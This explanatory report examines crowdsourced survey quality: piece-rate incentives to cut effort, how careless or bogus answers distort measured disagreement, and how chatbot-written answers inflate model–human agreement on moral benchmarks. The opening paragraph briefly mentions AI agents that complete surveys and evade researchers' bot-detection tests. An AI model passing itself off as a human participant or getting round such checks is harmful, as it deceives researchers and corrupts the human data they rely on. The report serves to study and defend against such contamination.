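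Any figure may also become outdated quickly, because it depends on what agents cost to run. Westwood put the cost of a typical survey at about five cents, against a payment of $1.50, yet the only agent that evaded all of Zhang and colleagues' tests lost more than $5 each time. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) argues that this gap is closing, because freely available agents reduce the need for the commercial services or considerable technical skill that earlier demonstrations mostly relied on. Today's low counts are therefore a poor guide to the future. Gordon, whose count is among the lowest, told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

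## Pay, piece rates and the incentive to cut effort

Using an AI agent to complete a survey is worthwhile only if the agent costs less than the survey pays. Workers can make a similar calculation before they click at random or paste a question into a chatbot, though these shortcuts mostly save them time.

Crowdwork usually pays a piece rate, a fixed sum for each approved task, so workers who hurry earn more per hour. Workers generally earn nothing for time spent looking for tasks, surveys they don't finish, or work that a researcher rejects.

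### What workers earned

*A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2017) uses data from a browser extension that 2,676 workers had installed to see their own hourly rates. The extension logged 3.8 million tasks between 2014 and early 2017. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4 percent earned more than the federal minimum wage of $7.25. Surveys paid better than most work, with a median of $4.88 an hour, compared with $1.24 for transcribing data.

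Tasks that workers started but never submitted took up 32 percent of the recorded time. That share is probably too high. Half of these tasks lasted less than 30 seconds, but the average was over six minutes. A few long tasks therefore made up much of the time, and workers may have left those open. Low rates also kept earnings down. When Hara and colleagues left out every task that paid nothing, the median hourly rate per task rose only from $2.54 to $3.31.

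Amazon never set a minimum rate. Prolific announced an increase in its hourly minimum from £5 or $6.50 to £6 or $8 (Haycraft Mee, 2022), but the minimum covers only the time spent on a study. Someone who spends 15 minutes of every hour looking for studies, and the rest on studies that pay $8 an hour, earns $6 an hour.

Prolific checks whether a study meets its minimum hourly rate using the median time that participants actually took, so up to half of them can take longer and earn less than the minimum. Participants who rush also make the hourly rate look higher. For example, a survey that pays $1 and takes ten minutes to answer properly pays $6 an hour, but if most participants skim through it in five minutes, it will appear to pay $12 an hour.

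The minimum may also be too low to attract a broad sample. Prolific cites research by Aksoy and Nevo (2025) that puts the necessary rate at about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and about $16 an hour for half-hour studies.

### When a shortcut pays

Suppose a task pays w and takes t minutes to do honestly. A worker could also finish it in s minutes, by skimming or by using a chatbot, but would then run a risk q of rejection. Honest work earns w/t per minute. The shortcut earns (1 − q)w/s on average, which is more whenever

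q < 1 − s/t.

Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for their five-minute survey, or $15 an hour. A worker who could cut corners and finish in two minutes would earn $37.50 an hour with no risk of rejection, or $30 an hour on average with a 20 percent risk. Honest work would pay better only if the risk were above 60 percent.

Real rejection rates are far below 60 percent. In the records that Hara and colleagues collected, requesters rejected 0.6 percent of the tasks whose outcome was known. On Prolific, researchers approved 99.6 percent of the AI-assisted submissions they decided on. Both figures leave out work that workers withdrew, sometimes to avoid a rejection on their record, so the true risk of going unpaid is somewhat higher, but it would have to be about a hundred times higher to reach 60 percent.

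The payment w does not appear in the final inequality, because doubling the pay doubles the earnings of honest and hasty workers alike. If workers behaved as the model assumes, higher pay on its own would not make them more careful.

A rejection can cost a worker more than the payment for one task, however, because it also lowers their approval rate, and nearly four in ten of the tasks that Hara and colleagues recorded required a minimum rate. Each rejection lowers the rate less for workers who have completed more tasks. Xu and Malkin, for example, admitted only people with an approval rate above 98 percent. A worker with 100 tasks on record would lose access to such a survey after two rejections, but one with 10,000 tasks could have nearly 200 rejections and still qualify.

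Let L be the value of this lost future work and q the risk of rejection. If the worker can earn $15 an hour elsewhere, the three minutes the shortcut saves are worth $0.75, and its expected cost is q(1.25 + L). At a rejection risk of 0.5 percent, L would have to be about $149 for the expected cost to match the gain. A single rejection rarely costs an experienced worker that much, but losing the account could, since someone who makes $50 a week would lose about that sum in three weeks. Paying $2.50 for the survey instead of $1.25 would raise the expected cost of the shortcut by less than one cent.

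### How well the model fits

Money gives almost all crowdworkers a reason to cut corners, but most do not seem to. Sehgal and colleagues found ChatGPT's help in only 1 percent of submissions, and several estimates of careless responding are close to one person in ten. ChatGPT use may be low partly because a chatbot saves no time on questions that need only a tick, but that does not explain why most people read the questions when they could click at random.

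Honesty and interest in the work probably explain much of why many workers don't cut effort despite the incentive to do so. *Frustration and ennui among Amazon MTurk workers* (Fowler, Jiao and Pitts, 2022) describes Marder and Fritz's interviews with 100 of the site's heaviest users. Many took pride in their work despite the tedium and low pay, and said they were not tempted to game the system. A popular workers' forum banned discussion of attention checks because it could affect researchers' results. But when Suri and colleagues paid workers according to the dice rolls they reported, some misreported their rolls even though the gain was small.

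Chatbot assistance was more common in submissions that took longer. This fits the incentive model if long tasks offer more time to save, but consulting a chatbot may itself have added the time. Xu and Malkin found no more suspected use in a ten-minute survey than in a five-minute one.

Assistance was also more common in better-paid submissions, even after Sehgal and colleagues adjusted for length. The model does not predict this. The most likely explanation is that demanding tasks both pay more and lead more people to use a chatbot. Prolific, for example, advises researchers to pay more for complex or mentally tiring work.

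Suspected language model users in Xu and Malkin's survey were no faster than anyone else, which seems to contradict the model more directly, because a shortcut that saves no time brings no gain. But completion time measures how long a survey was open, and 61 percent of the workers whom Hara and colleagues tracked sometimes held several tasks at once. A worker with three surveys open can record ten minutes on each while working on each for only a few.

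### Experiments with higher pay

Most experiments support the model's prediction that higher pay alone does not make people more careful. *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research* (Keith, Tay and Harms, 2017) reviews several from Mechanical Turk. In one, by Mason and Watts, better-paid workers did more tasks but were no more accurate. They also came to think their work was worth more, so the extra money did not motivate them further. Litman and colleagues found that pay generally did not affect the internal consistency of questionnaire answers.

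In *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research*, Auer, Behrend and colleagues (2021) hired 359 Mechanical Turk workers for a two-part survey. They varied the pay for the first part, from $0.50 to $2.00, and the raise for the second. Pay had no substantial effect on how well people performed, but it strongly affected whether they returned for the second part. Thirty percent of the best-paid group dropped out, compared with 82 percent of the worst-paid.

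In *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research*, Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023) offered 225 people on Prolific either $7.25 or $14.50 an hour for two short learning games and a questionnaire. Forty percent of the lower-paid participants dropped out, compared with 23 percent of the higher-paid.

Prolific tells researchers that this study also found better data quality at higher pay, but the evidence for that is thin. Across all participants, hourly pay and accuracy in the games had a correlation of 0.16, which was barely statistically significant, and the correlation was not significant within any group. Hourly pay also depended partly on how fast each person worked, so the correlation does not isolate the effect of the pay offered.

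Higher pay may improve data quality more where the money is worth more. Ritchey and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which raising pay to $10 an hour improved the data from workers in India but not from those in the United States. In terms of the model, an account that brings in $10 an hour is more valuable to someone with few other ways to earn that much, so the fear of losing it may be a stronger reason to work carefully.

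Paying by results works better than paying a larger flat fee, at least for some work. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues found that bonuses for good work improved quality on some Mechanical Turk tasks. *The motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives* re-analyses an experiment in which workers alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes. Payments such as an extra cent for every 100 presses raised output above that of workers on a flat fee, and worked much better than encouragement.

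Researchers who study values can't easily reward correct answers, because questions about moral opinions don't have them. If they paid a bonus for agreeing with other respondents, workers would earn the most by guessing the majority view, and minority opinions would disappear from the human reference data.

Pay can still affect the answers by changing who takes part. According to Prolific, Aksoy and Nevo found that the lowest rate a person will accept is related to their attention span and economic preferences. A low-paying survey could therefore attract people who are less attentive or have different economic preferences, even if the rate had no effect on how hard they tried. Selective dropout also makes the experiments harder to interpret, because if the least patient people leave when pay is low, those who remain may look as careful as a well-paid group.

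### Why workers turn to a model

Workers also report motives other than saving time. Schirra and colleagues interviewed 17 people who take part in online studies and, according to Xu and Malkin, found that they used language models to polish their answers rather than create them. Seventeen interviews cannot show how common this is, and people have reason to make their behaviour sound as acceptable as possible when talking to a researcher. However, the Prolific participants surveyed by Zhang, Xu and Alvero gave a similar account.

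Some workers may use a chatbot because they think it helps the researcher. CloudResearch suggests that participants do not always realise that AI-written answers are unwelcome, and that some see a chatbot as a way to improve their contribution. Workers with weak English have reason to think so, since awkward sentences may look careless to the person who decides whether to pay them. In the summarising experiments, a model did preserve more of the key terms. A respondent who has learned from such tasks to value polished text may apply the same standard to a question about euthanasia.

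Others want to avoid the effort of thinking. Writing a paragraph about why an act is wrong is tiring, and a person may prefer to spend eight minutes prompting a model and pasting its answer than six minutes writing their own. This would explain why people use a model even when it saves them no time. Confusing questions make this more tempting. In Zulkey's account, Janet Xu says that participants who are confused, frustrated or overloaded with information stop paying full attention.

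Financial pressure can also push individual workers into deception, which is distinct from organised fraud for profit. Data & Society's *Chatbots in Disguise* is about people who used chatbots to pass as suitable participants in interviews about mental health. It discusses whether researchers could learn something about insecure work from these "fake" responses.

### Tedium and unfair rejection

Workers also have complaints about the quality of research. Fowler and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers how academic surveys could be made less frustrating and received 1,369 usable answers. Nearly half of the respondents had completed more than 30 academic surveys in the previous week. The typical worker in that group had completed about 65, or more than nine a day, and few people could give the last of that many surveys as much thought as the first.

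Fowler and colleagues cite a survey by Moss and others of more than 4,000 American workers, who were no more financially vulnerable than the general population and rarely described requesters as abusive. But a quarter of the workers in a Pew survey got all or most of their income from Mechanical Turk. One worker emailed a research team to beg for approval, saying they needed the money to feed their child. Mechanical Turk let requesters refuse payment and keep the data, so a worker who had answered in good faith could go unpaid.

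Honest workers now also risk rejection because a check wrongly finds that they used AI. Prolific lists a failed authenticity check among the possible grounds for refusing payment, subject to conditions, and warns that mistakes penalise participants unfairly. Even a small error rate adds up for regular workers. The workers whose chat histories Sehgal and colleagues examined averaged about 1,750 submissions each. If every submission contained a paragraph, and a detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of human writing, an honest worker would be wrongly flagged 17 or 18 times. If the detector wrongly flagged 5 percent, as some do with second-language writers, and researchers rejected every flagged answer, the worker's approval rate would fall to 95 percent, too low for any study with an entry requirement like Xu and Malkin's.

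False rejections also weaken the incentive to be honest. If honest work carries a rejection risk h of its own, the shortcut pays whenever

q < 1 − (1 − h)s/t.

If honest workers in the five-minute survey faced a 10 percent risk of rejection, the rejection risk needed to deter shortcuts would rise from 60 to 64 percent. Rejecting more work will therefore deter shortcuts only if researchers can distinguish them from honest answers.

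## How careless answers distort measured disagreement

Careless answers tend to err in one direction, because people who don't read a question answer it the same way whatever the truth is. A larger sample would overcome these errors only if they fell above and below the truth equally often. Researchers can seldom tell careless answers from honest ones, so some keep both and recruit more people. *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures* (Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues, 2023) describes a common view that careless answers are unsystematic error, which a larger sample will overcome.

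Suppose that a share c of respondents is careless and says "yes" at a rate y to any question, while a share p of attentive respondents says "yes". The survey then gives

reported share = (1 − c)p + cy.

The error averages c(y − p), regardless of how many people take part. This is a simple case of Huber's contamination model, which *An Exact Marginal Likelihood for Inference under Careless Responding* (2026) describes as the standard way to represent careless data. Researchers could correct the result if they knew c and y, but they usually know neither.

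### Rare views

If 2 percent of attentive people hold a view, and 6 percent of the sample are bogus respondents who say "yes" 80 percent of the time, the measured rate is 0.94 × 2 + 0.06 × 80 = 6.7 percent. The view looks more than three times as common as it is, and bogus respondents supply 72 percent of the "yes" answers. As with the bleach survey, the distortion shrinks as the view becomes more common, and it disappears for a view that 80 percent hold.

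The error can be large. In December 2023, an opt-in poll by *The Economist* and YouGov found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed with the statement "The Holocaust is a myth". A month later, Pew Research Center asked the question with the same wording to 5,140 adults from its randomly sampled panel, and only 3 percent of those under 30 agreed, the same as in every other age group (*Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results*, 2024). In the opt-in poll, 48 percent of young adults said abortion should always be illegal or be legal only in special circumstances, compared with 23 percent in Pew's panel.

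YouGov later found the likely cause. Its chief scientist, Douglas Rivers, told Undark for *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* that the survey team had relaxed its standards for people under 30 to get enough of them, and that it should have excluded about half of that group. If the other half held the same views as Pew's panel, the formula implies that the half that should have been excluded called the Holocaust a myth 37 percent of the time (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 37 = 20) and chose one of the two restrictive answers on abortion 73 percent of the time. Both rates are believable for people who tick boxes without reading.

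Pew Research Center also criticised the question's wording, because people who are confused or have no opinion tend to agree with statements, and "is a myth" is ambiguous. Those faults can't explain the gap between the two surveys on their own, since both used the same words. But they make the question especially vulnerable to careless answers, because anyone who agrees with everything counts as a Holocaust denier. Some age differences in Pew's survey were real. Young adults, for example, were less likely than older ones to say that Israel has a right to exist.

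Survey measures of belief in conspiracy theories have the same weakness. The political scientist Sunshine Hillygus told Undark that she and Jesse Lopez had identified more than half of the people who claimed to believe in such theories as "survey trolls". The theories included Pizzagate, a false story about Hillary Clinton and child trafficking.

Some methods for uncovering unpopular views make the problem worse. In the crosswise design, respondents see a sensitive statement next to a harmless one whose frequency the researcher knows, such as "my mother was born in January". They report only whether their two answers would be the same or different, which keeps the sensitive answer private. But random responses pull the estimate toward 50 percent, which makes rare views look more common than they are. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020)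 cites estimates that 12 to 30 percent of respondents in such surveys are inattentive. If they all answer at random, a view that 2 percent hold will appear to have 8 to 16 percent support.

### Disagreement among people

Researchers often judge a model by comparing how well it agrees with people to how well people agree with one another. Careless answers affect agreement between people more, because either answer in a human pair could be careless.

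Take a yes/no item on which any two attentive raters agree 90 percent of the time, and suppose that 10 percent of answers are random. Both answers in a pair are attentive 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the time. In the other 19 percent at least one is random, and a random answer matches anything half the time. So

human–human agreement = 0.81 × 0.90 + 0.19 × 0.50 = 0.824.

Now suppose a model matches attentive raters exactly as often as they match one another, 90 percent of the time. Only the human answer in each pair can be random, so

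model–human agreement = 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.86.

The model scores 86 percent and people score 82, so the model appears to agree with people more often than they agree with each other. A worse model that matched attentive raters only 86 percent of the time would score 82 percent, the same as people. In general, if a share c of raters answer at random and attentive raters agree with each other at a rate a, a model that matches attentive raters at the same rate gets a false lead of c(1 − c)(a − ½).

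Many careless respondents agree with statements rather than click at random. Of the 126 students in *More than just noise* who failed to select "Neutral" when told to, 122 chose "agree" or "strongly agree". Random clickers who missed "Neutral" would have chosen one of those two options about half the time.

People who always say "yes" agree with one another, so their effect on measured agreement depends on whether the majority says yes or no. Attentive raters agree 90 percent of the time when they split about 95 to 5. The table compares the effect of yes-sayers, when they give a tenth of the answers, with that of random answering. The model in the last column again behaves like an attentive rater.

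| Careless answers (10% of the total) | Two people agree (%) | Model and person agree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 |
| Random | 82 | 86 |
| Always "yes", and most attentive raters say "yes" | 91 | 90 |
| Always "yes", and most attentive raters say "no" | 75 | 82 |

The bottom row applies when a researcher asks "Is this acceptable?" about a series of cruel acts. People would seem to disagree in a quarter of comparisons, although attentive people disagree in only a tenth. If the researcher asked "Is this wrong?" about the same acts, the measured disagreement would be close to the normal range.

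A model can also match human raters more often than they match one another even when every rater is attentive. If attentive raters split 95 to 5 on an item, a model that always gives the majority answer matches 95 percent of them, while two raters match each other only 90 percent of the time. The model has this 5-point lead because it never gives the minority answer. If 10 percent of the raters' answers are random, the figures fall to 90 and 82 percent, and the lead grows to 8 points.

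### The gap between people and a model

Careless answers also change the measured gap between the human answers and the model's. Suppose 80 percent of attentive people call an act wrong, and a model does so 95 percent of the time. If a tenth of the human answers are random, the human share falls to 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77 percent. The gap widens from 15 points to 18, although neither the model nor anyone's opinion has changed.

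Careless answers also make human opinion look more varied than it is. Two attentive people picked at random disagree about this act 32 percent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), compared with 35 percent for two people from the contaminated sample. A researcher using this sample to test whether models flatten the diversity of human views would find some flattening even if a model's answers varied exactly as much as those of attentive people.

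The error can also make a model look better. If the model called the act wrong only 60 percent of the time, random answers would narrow the gap from 20 points to 17. Yes-sayers can hide more of the gap. Suppose 2 percent of attentive people find an act acceptable and a model says so 10 percent of the time. The bogus respondents from the first example would raise the human figure to 6.7 percent and shrink the gap from 8 points to about 3. Careless answers would then make a permissive model seem close to public opinion.

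On rating scales, careless people as a group score nearer the midpoint than attentive people. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, give the example that most workers are satisfied with their jobs, so careless answers make a workforce look less content than it is. If 10 percent of answers to a moral survey with a seven-point scale were random, a scenario that attentive people rate at 1.5 would average 1.75, and one they rate at 6.5 would average 6.25.

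A correlation between human averages and a model's ratings is less sensitive to careless answers. In the example, every average moves a tenth of the way towards 4, the midpoint of the scale, so the scenarios keep their order and relative spacing, and the correlation stays the same apart from chance variation. This holds only if carelessness is equally common for every scenario, which may not be the case if people tire and the scenarios always appear in the same order.

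Measured differences between groups are less reliable, because some groups contain more careless respondents than others. On Mercer's question about undocumented immigrants, 44 percent of people who said they were Hispanic chose the stricter answer when it came first, and 27 percent when it came second. Among all adults, the figures were 43 and 34 percent. A researcher who used only the second order would report a 7-point disagreement between Hispanic adults and the public, while one who used only the first would report a 1-point disagreement.

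### Correlations that carelessness creates

Careless answers can make unrelated views appear correlated. Suppose 2 percent of attentive people approve of torturing prisoners and 2 percent approve of poisoning a neighbour's dog, with no connection between the two views. Suppose also that 6 percent of the sample are bogus respondents who say "yes" to any question 80 percent of the time. Among everyone who approves of torture, 58 percent also approve of poisoning the dog, compared with 6.7 percent of the whole sample. The correlation between the two answers is 0.55, and bogus respondents account for all of it.

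When careless answers average near the midpoint of a rating scale, their effect on the correlation between two scales depends on how far the attentive averages are from the midpoint. If c is the share of careless respondents, and d₁ and d₂ are the differences between the careless and attentive averages on the two scales, mixing the groups adds c(1 − c)d₁d₂ to the covariance, which has the same sign as the correlation. This term is small when attentive people average near the midpoint on either scale. Otherwise, it is positive if both attentive averages are on the same side of the midpoint and negative if they are on opposite sides.

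Huang, Liu and Bowling (2015), in *Insufficient Effort Responding*, tested this idea against the traditional view that carelessness only weakens correlations. In a personality questionnaire and a simulation, the effect of carelessness depended on the attentive respondents' average, as predicted. A third study, of employees, showed how carelessness can distort the relationship between two measures. They concluded that carelessness inflates correlations when averages lie away from the midpoint, so researchers too often report relationships that don't exist.

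Zorowitz and colleagues found the same effect between questionnaires and behaviour. They recruited 386 people, 186 on Mechanical Turk and 200 on Prolific, who filled in questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms and then played a game in which they had to learn by trial and error which of three options was rewarded most often. In the questionnaires, 85 people (22 percent) failed at least one trap question, but only 26 (7 percent) played the game no better than chance.

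People flagged by the trap questions seemed much more unwell than everyone else, because most attentive people report few symptoms. They averaged 10.2 on a mania scale, compared with 3.9 for everyone else, and 10.7 on a depression scale, compared with 4.8. Excluding them reduced the share of the sample that reached the clinical threshold for mania from 13 percent to 4 percent, close to the 5 percent expected in the general population.

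In the full sample, people with more symptoms of mania, depression or anxiety did worse on almost every measure of the game. Removing the 7 percent who had played at chance level barely changed this. Removing the 22 percent flagged in the questionnaires eliminated many of the correlations, including all those between depression and performance. A smaller sample makes any correlation harder to detect, so the researchers also removed the same number of people at random. Most of the correlations survived the random removal, so the smaller sample was not the main reason they disappeared when the flagged people were removed.

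A second experiment with 393 people used a harder game and different questionnaires, after the recruitment platforms had tightened their quality controls. This time 14 percent failed the trap questions, and spurious correlations appeared again. Unlike in the first experiment, screening on the game alone removed these correlations, but the researchers could not say when that would work in other data.

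Larger samples made false findings more likely. Zorowitz and colleagues drew artificial samples of different sizes from their data while keeping the share of careless people fixed. The spurious correlation between depression and one measure of learning stayed about the same size, but it reached statistical significance more often as the sample grew, except when carelessness was very rare. A correlation must be at least about 0.20 to be significant with 100 people, but only about 0.11 with 300, so a spurious correlation of 0.15 would usually be significant in the larger sample but not in the smaller one.

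Carelessness can also weaken real relationships. *A novel CFA+EFA model to detect aberrant respondents* (2023) notes that random answers usually lower the correlations between items. Repeating the same answer lowers them if it affects a few items, but raises them if it affects many. These errors matter when researchers use correlations to infer a small number of underlying values, such as a general concern for fairness, from many separate judgements. *Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data* (2024) cites a finding that careless respondents can severely bias such an analysis even when they make up 5 percent of the sample.

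Removing careless respondents does not remove every false correlation, because attentive respondents also have habits in how they use a scale. *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health* (Sarna, Dar and Mazor, 2026) re-examines the links that large online studies had found between psychiatric traits and confidence in one's own judgement. It suggests these links may come largely from inattention and from a general preference for high or low numbers, which carries over from the symptom questions to the confidence ratings.

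### Telling dissent from error

If 95 percent of raters call an act wrong, the other 5 percent may have misread the question, ticked a box at random, or thought about it and disagreed. A single answer is not enough to tell which, but a second answer from the same person helps.

Suppose the raters from the earlier example answer the same yes/no items again a week later, and 10 percent of answers are random each time. If nobody's opinion has changed, people match their own earlier answers 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 90.5 percent of the time. Chance agreement is 50 percent, so this is 40.5 points above chance, or 81 percent of the 50 points that perfectly consistent people would reach. Different people agree with each other 82.4 percent of the time, which is 32.4 points above chance. Dividing 32.4 by 0.81 gives 40 points, so the true agreement rate is 90 percent and the remaining 10 percent is real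 disagreement.

The calculation assumes that everyone occasionally lapses. If instead a tenth of the people click at random throughout both surveys and the rest never do, self-agreement is 95 percent, and the same correction gives only 86 percent. But the careless people are then easy to find, because they match their own answers only half the time, while sincere dissenters are consistent. Someone who takes the unpopular side on ten items and repeats all ten answers is very unlikely to be clicking at random, because a random clicker would match all ten only about once in a thousand attempts.

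People who agree with statements regardless of content also give the same answers twice, so the second survey should reverse the wording of some items to expose them. Even then, people may remember their earlier answers, and those who have changed their minds will look careless.

Rater models are meant to separate good answers from bad ones without asking anyone twice. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known one in 1979, for cases in which several clinicians assess the same patients. It starts with a guess at the right answer for each item, such as the majority vote. It then estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, and uses those error rates to re-estimate the right answers, giving more weight to reliable raters. These two steps repeat until the results settle. MACE, which Dirk Hovy and colleagues introduced in 2013 for crowdsourced labels, estimates how often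 each rater ignores the item and answers from habit, for example by always ticking the first option. It assumes that the rater otherwise gives the right answer.

Both methods assume that every item has one right answer. This is reasonable for a diagnosis or a transcription, but on a moral question it makes them count dissent as error. Suppose three raters each have an estimated accuracy of 90 percent, and two call an act wrong while one calls it acceptable. If both answers start out equally likely, the Dawid–Skene model gives 9 to 1 odds that "wrong" is the correct answer. A fourth rater, who has disagreed with the majority on 80 percent of earlier items, also says "acceptable". Because the model treats this rater as someone who usually gives the opposite of the right answer, it counts the vote as evidence against "acceptable", and the odds in favour of "wrong" rise to 36 to 1.

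MACE would more likely treat the fourth rater as someone who answers from habit, and give their votes little weight. Any filter based on agreement with the majority has this fault. A random clicker agrees with the majority on half of all yes/no items, while a person with unusual convictions may agree on only a fifth, so a cutoff strict enough to remove the clicker also removes the dissenter. If a tenth of honest raters hold the minority view and the filter removes them all, the score of a model that always gives the majority answer will rise from 90 to 100 percent.

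These models are still useful if researchers estimate reliability from questions that have a right answer. In the story of the man who takes his neighbour's bicycle after asking permission, one such question is whether he asked. If a rater who gets such facts right across many scenarios condemns an act that others accept, researchers have reason to treat that answer as sincere rather than careless. Researchers can also fit a model that allows for several groups of raters with different views, though it may be unable to distinguish a small minority from noise.

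Zorowitz and colleagues checked whether their screening removed the people they wanted to study. They gave similar trap items to 35 patients with depression, confirmed by clinical interview, and 17 healthy people. The patients failed in 10 of 45 sessions (22 percent) and the healthy people in 6 of 20 (30 percent), so patients did not seem more likely to fail, although the groups were small. A researcher studying moral minorities could run the same check on people who had already explained their views in an interview.

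Asking for a reason is the most direct way to understand an unusual answer. A rater who writes "he stole it" about the borrowed bicycle has missed that he had permission, while one who writes "neighbours should not lend things they may need back" has understood that the bicycle was lent. But an honest rater may be unable to put an intuition into words, and a chatbot can supply a fluent reason for a box ticked at random. People reading the reasons may also mistake an argument they find morally repugnant for a failure to understand the question. They can reduce that risk by judging only whether the reason fits the facts of the scenario, without seeing how many other raters agreed.

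## How model-written answers inflate model–human agreement

Answers written by a language model mostly raise an agreement score, because the model that wrote them tends to resemble the one under test, whereas careless answers can raise or lower it. Veselovsky and colleagues raised the problem in 2023, when researchers wanted crowdworkers to check the output of language models just as crowdworkers were starting to use those models themselves. In the extreme case, if every worker pasted every question into ChatGPT, a researcher who then tested ChatGPT against these "human" answers would find almost perfect agreement and learn nothing about people.

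### Scoring a model partly against itself

Suppose a share h of people would call an act wrong if they all answered for themselves, and the model under test calls it wrong in a share m of its answers. If that same model supplies a share p of the recorded answers, then

recorded share = (1 − p)h + pm

measured gap = m − recorded share = (1 − p)(m − h).

Every gap is multiplied by 1 − p. In the case of the woman who looks through her partner's messages, 60 percent of people and 80 percent of the model's answers called the act wrong. If the model wrote 30 percent of the answers recorded as human, the human figure rises to 66 percent and the gap falls from 20 points to 14. The score based on all three options rises from 0.80 to 0.86. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) measures the absolute difference between the shares of people and of model answers that find an act acceptable, so contamination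 would shrink its gaps in the same proportion.

Correlations rise too. Suppose that, across many scenarios, the true human averages and the model's ratings vary by the same amount and correlate at ρ. Then

measured correlation = [(1 − p)ρ + p] / √[(1 − p)² + p² + 2p(1 − p)ρ].

The numerator combines human answers, which correlate with the model at ρ, and model-written answers, which correlate with it perfectly. The denominator adjusts for the smaller variation of the mixture. If the true correlation is 0.50, the measured correlation is 0.51 when 1 percent of the answers come from the model, 0.58 at 10 percent and 0.73 at 30 percent.

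Model-written answers inflate a correlation less when it is already high. Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 for GPT-3.5. If the model had written 30 percent of the answers, the true correlation would still have to be 0.90, so even heavy contamination could not have produced their result from weak agreement.

Contamination affects benchmarks that keep only the majority answer differently, leaving most labels unchanged and flipping a few. If a share h of people favour one answer and the model always gives the other, the model's answer becomes the majority once the share p of model-written answers exceeds 1 − 1/(2h). Labels on contested questions are the most likely to flip, since an 80 to 20 split takes 37.5 percent contamination to reverse, while a 55 to 45 split takes only about 9 percent.

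Contamination can also make a model seem to agree with people more often than people agree with one another. Suppose two people agree 80 percent of the time, a person and the model also agree 80 percent of the time, and the model always gives the same answer to a given question. If 10 percent of the recorded answers come from the model, it will match 82 percent of them, while two recorded answers will match each other only 80.2 percent of the time.

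### When the assumptions fail

The correlation formula assumes that people's average ratings and the model's ratings are equally spread out, but models often give more extreme answers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Takemoto's work with the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models favoured the same outcomes as people overall, but chose them almost every time, while people were more divided. If a model's ratings are twice as spread out as the human averages, 10 percent contamination raises a correlation of 0.50 to 0.64, compared with 0.58 when the spreads are equal. The formula for gaps doesn't depend on the spread.

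Both formulas assume that workers use the model equally often for every item. But workers may well use it more for difficult dilemmas, which could be the ones where people and models differ most. Suppose half the items are easy, with a gap of 4 points and no model use, and half are hard, with a gap of 36 points and 20 percent model use. Model use averages 10 percent, but it reduces the average gap from 20 points to 16.4, as much as 18 percent model use on every item would.

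The formulas also assume that workers copy the model's answer unchanged and that the model answers them as it answers the researcher. A worker might instead ask what most Americans would say and get an answer closer to public opinion, which would weaken the inflation.

Workers may also use a different model from the one under test. If that other model calls the act wrong in a share a of its answers, then

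measured gap = (m − h) − p(a − h).

In the same example, people answer "wrong" 60 percent of the time, the tested model does so 80 percent of the time, and 30 percent of the workers' answers are model-written. If the workers' model answers "wrong" 70 percent of the time, the gap falls from 20 points to 17. At 90 percent, it falls to 11, below the 14 points that would result if the workers had used the tested model itself. At 40 percent, the gap grows to 26. A different model therefore usually inflates agreement if it differs from human opinion in the same direction as the tested model, and reduces agreement if it differs in the opposite direction.

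For correlations, the result depends on how closely the two models resemble each other. If each correlates at 0.50 with people and they have nothing else in common, they correlate with each other at 0.25 (0.50 × 0.50). At low contamination rates, any closer resemblance raises the measured correlation. With 10 percent contamination, a true correlation of 0.50 becomes 0.57 if the two models correlate at 0.90, 0.52 if they correlate at 0.50, and 0.47 if they are uncorrelated.

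### How alike models' moral answers are

Recent models give very similar moral verdicts. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected new answers from human annotators and several models to 500 items selected from ETHICS. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with one another 91 percent of the time on average. Human annotators agreed with one another 88 percent of the time, and each of the three models matched the human majority on 88 to 89 percent of items.

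Contamination would change these verdict scores very little, because the models match people almost as often as they match one another. If another leading model had supplied a tenth of the majority labels, measured model–human agreement would be about 0.3 percentage points higher.

Model-written answers could inflate agreement far more on the reasons for a verdict than on the verdict itself. When annotators judged an everyday act wrong, they chose their reasons from ten principles, such as harm, justice and gratitude. Machidon and colleagues measured overlap as the number of principles both annotators chose, divided by the number at least one of them chose. The average was 0.42 between two people, 0.69 between two leading models, and 0.35 between a person and a model. If a leading model had supplied a third of the "human" reasons, the overlap between models and people would rise from 0.35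 to about 0.46, while the overlap between people would stay at about 0.42, so models would appear to agree with people more than people agree with each other. These estimates are approximate because the 0.35 average also includes smaller open models.

Different models can also depart from human opinion in the same direction. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people on Prolific and 26 models about 25 legal quantities, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home. The models' answers broadly tracked people's but varied less and tended to favour governments and corporations more. If most of the models share that tendency, workers who consulted almost any of them would have moved the human averages towards the other models' answers.

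Patel and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources and removed extreme answers to each question. Removing outliers is sensible when a few people type absurd numbers, but it does nothing about model-written answers, which usually fall well within the human range. Model-written answers therefore make up a slightly larger share of what remains.

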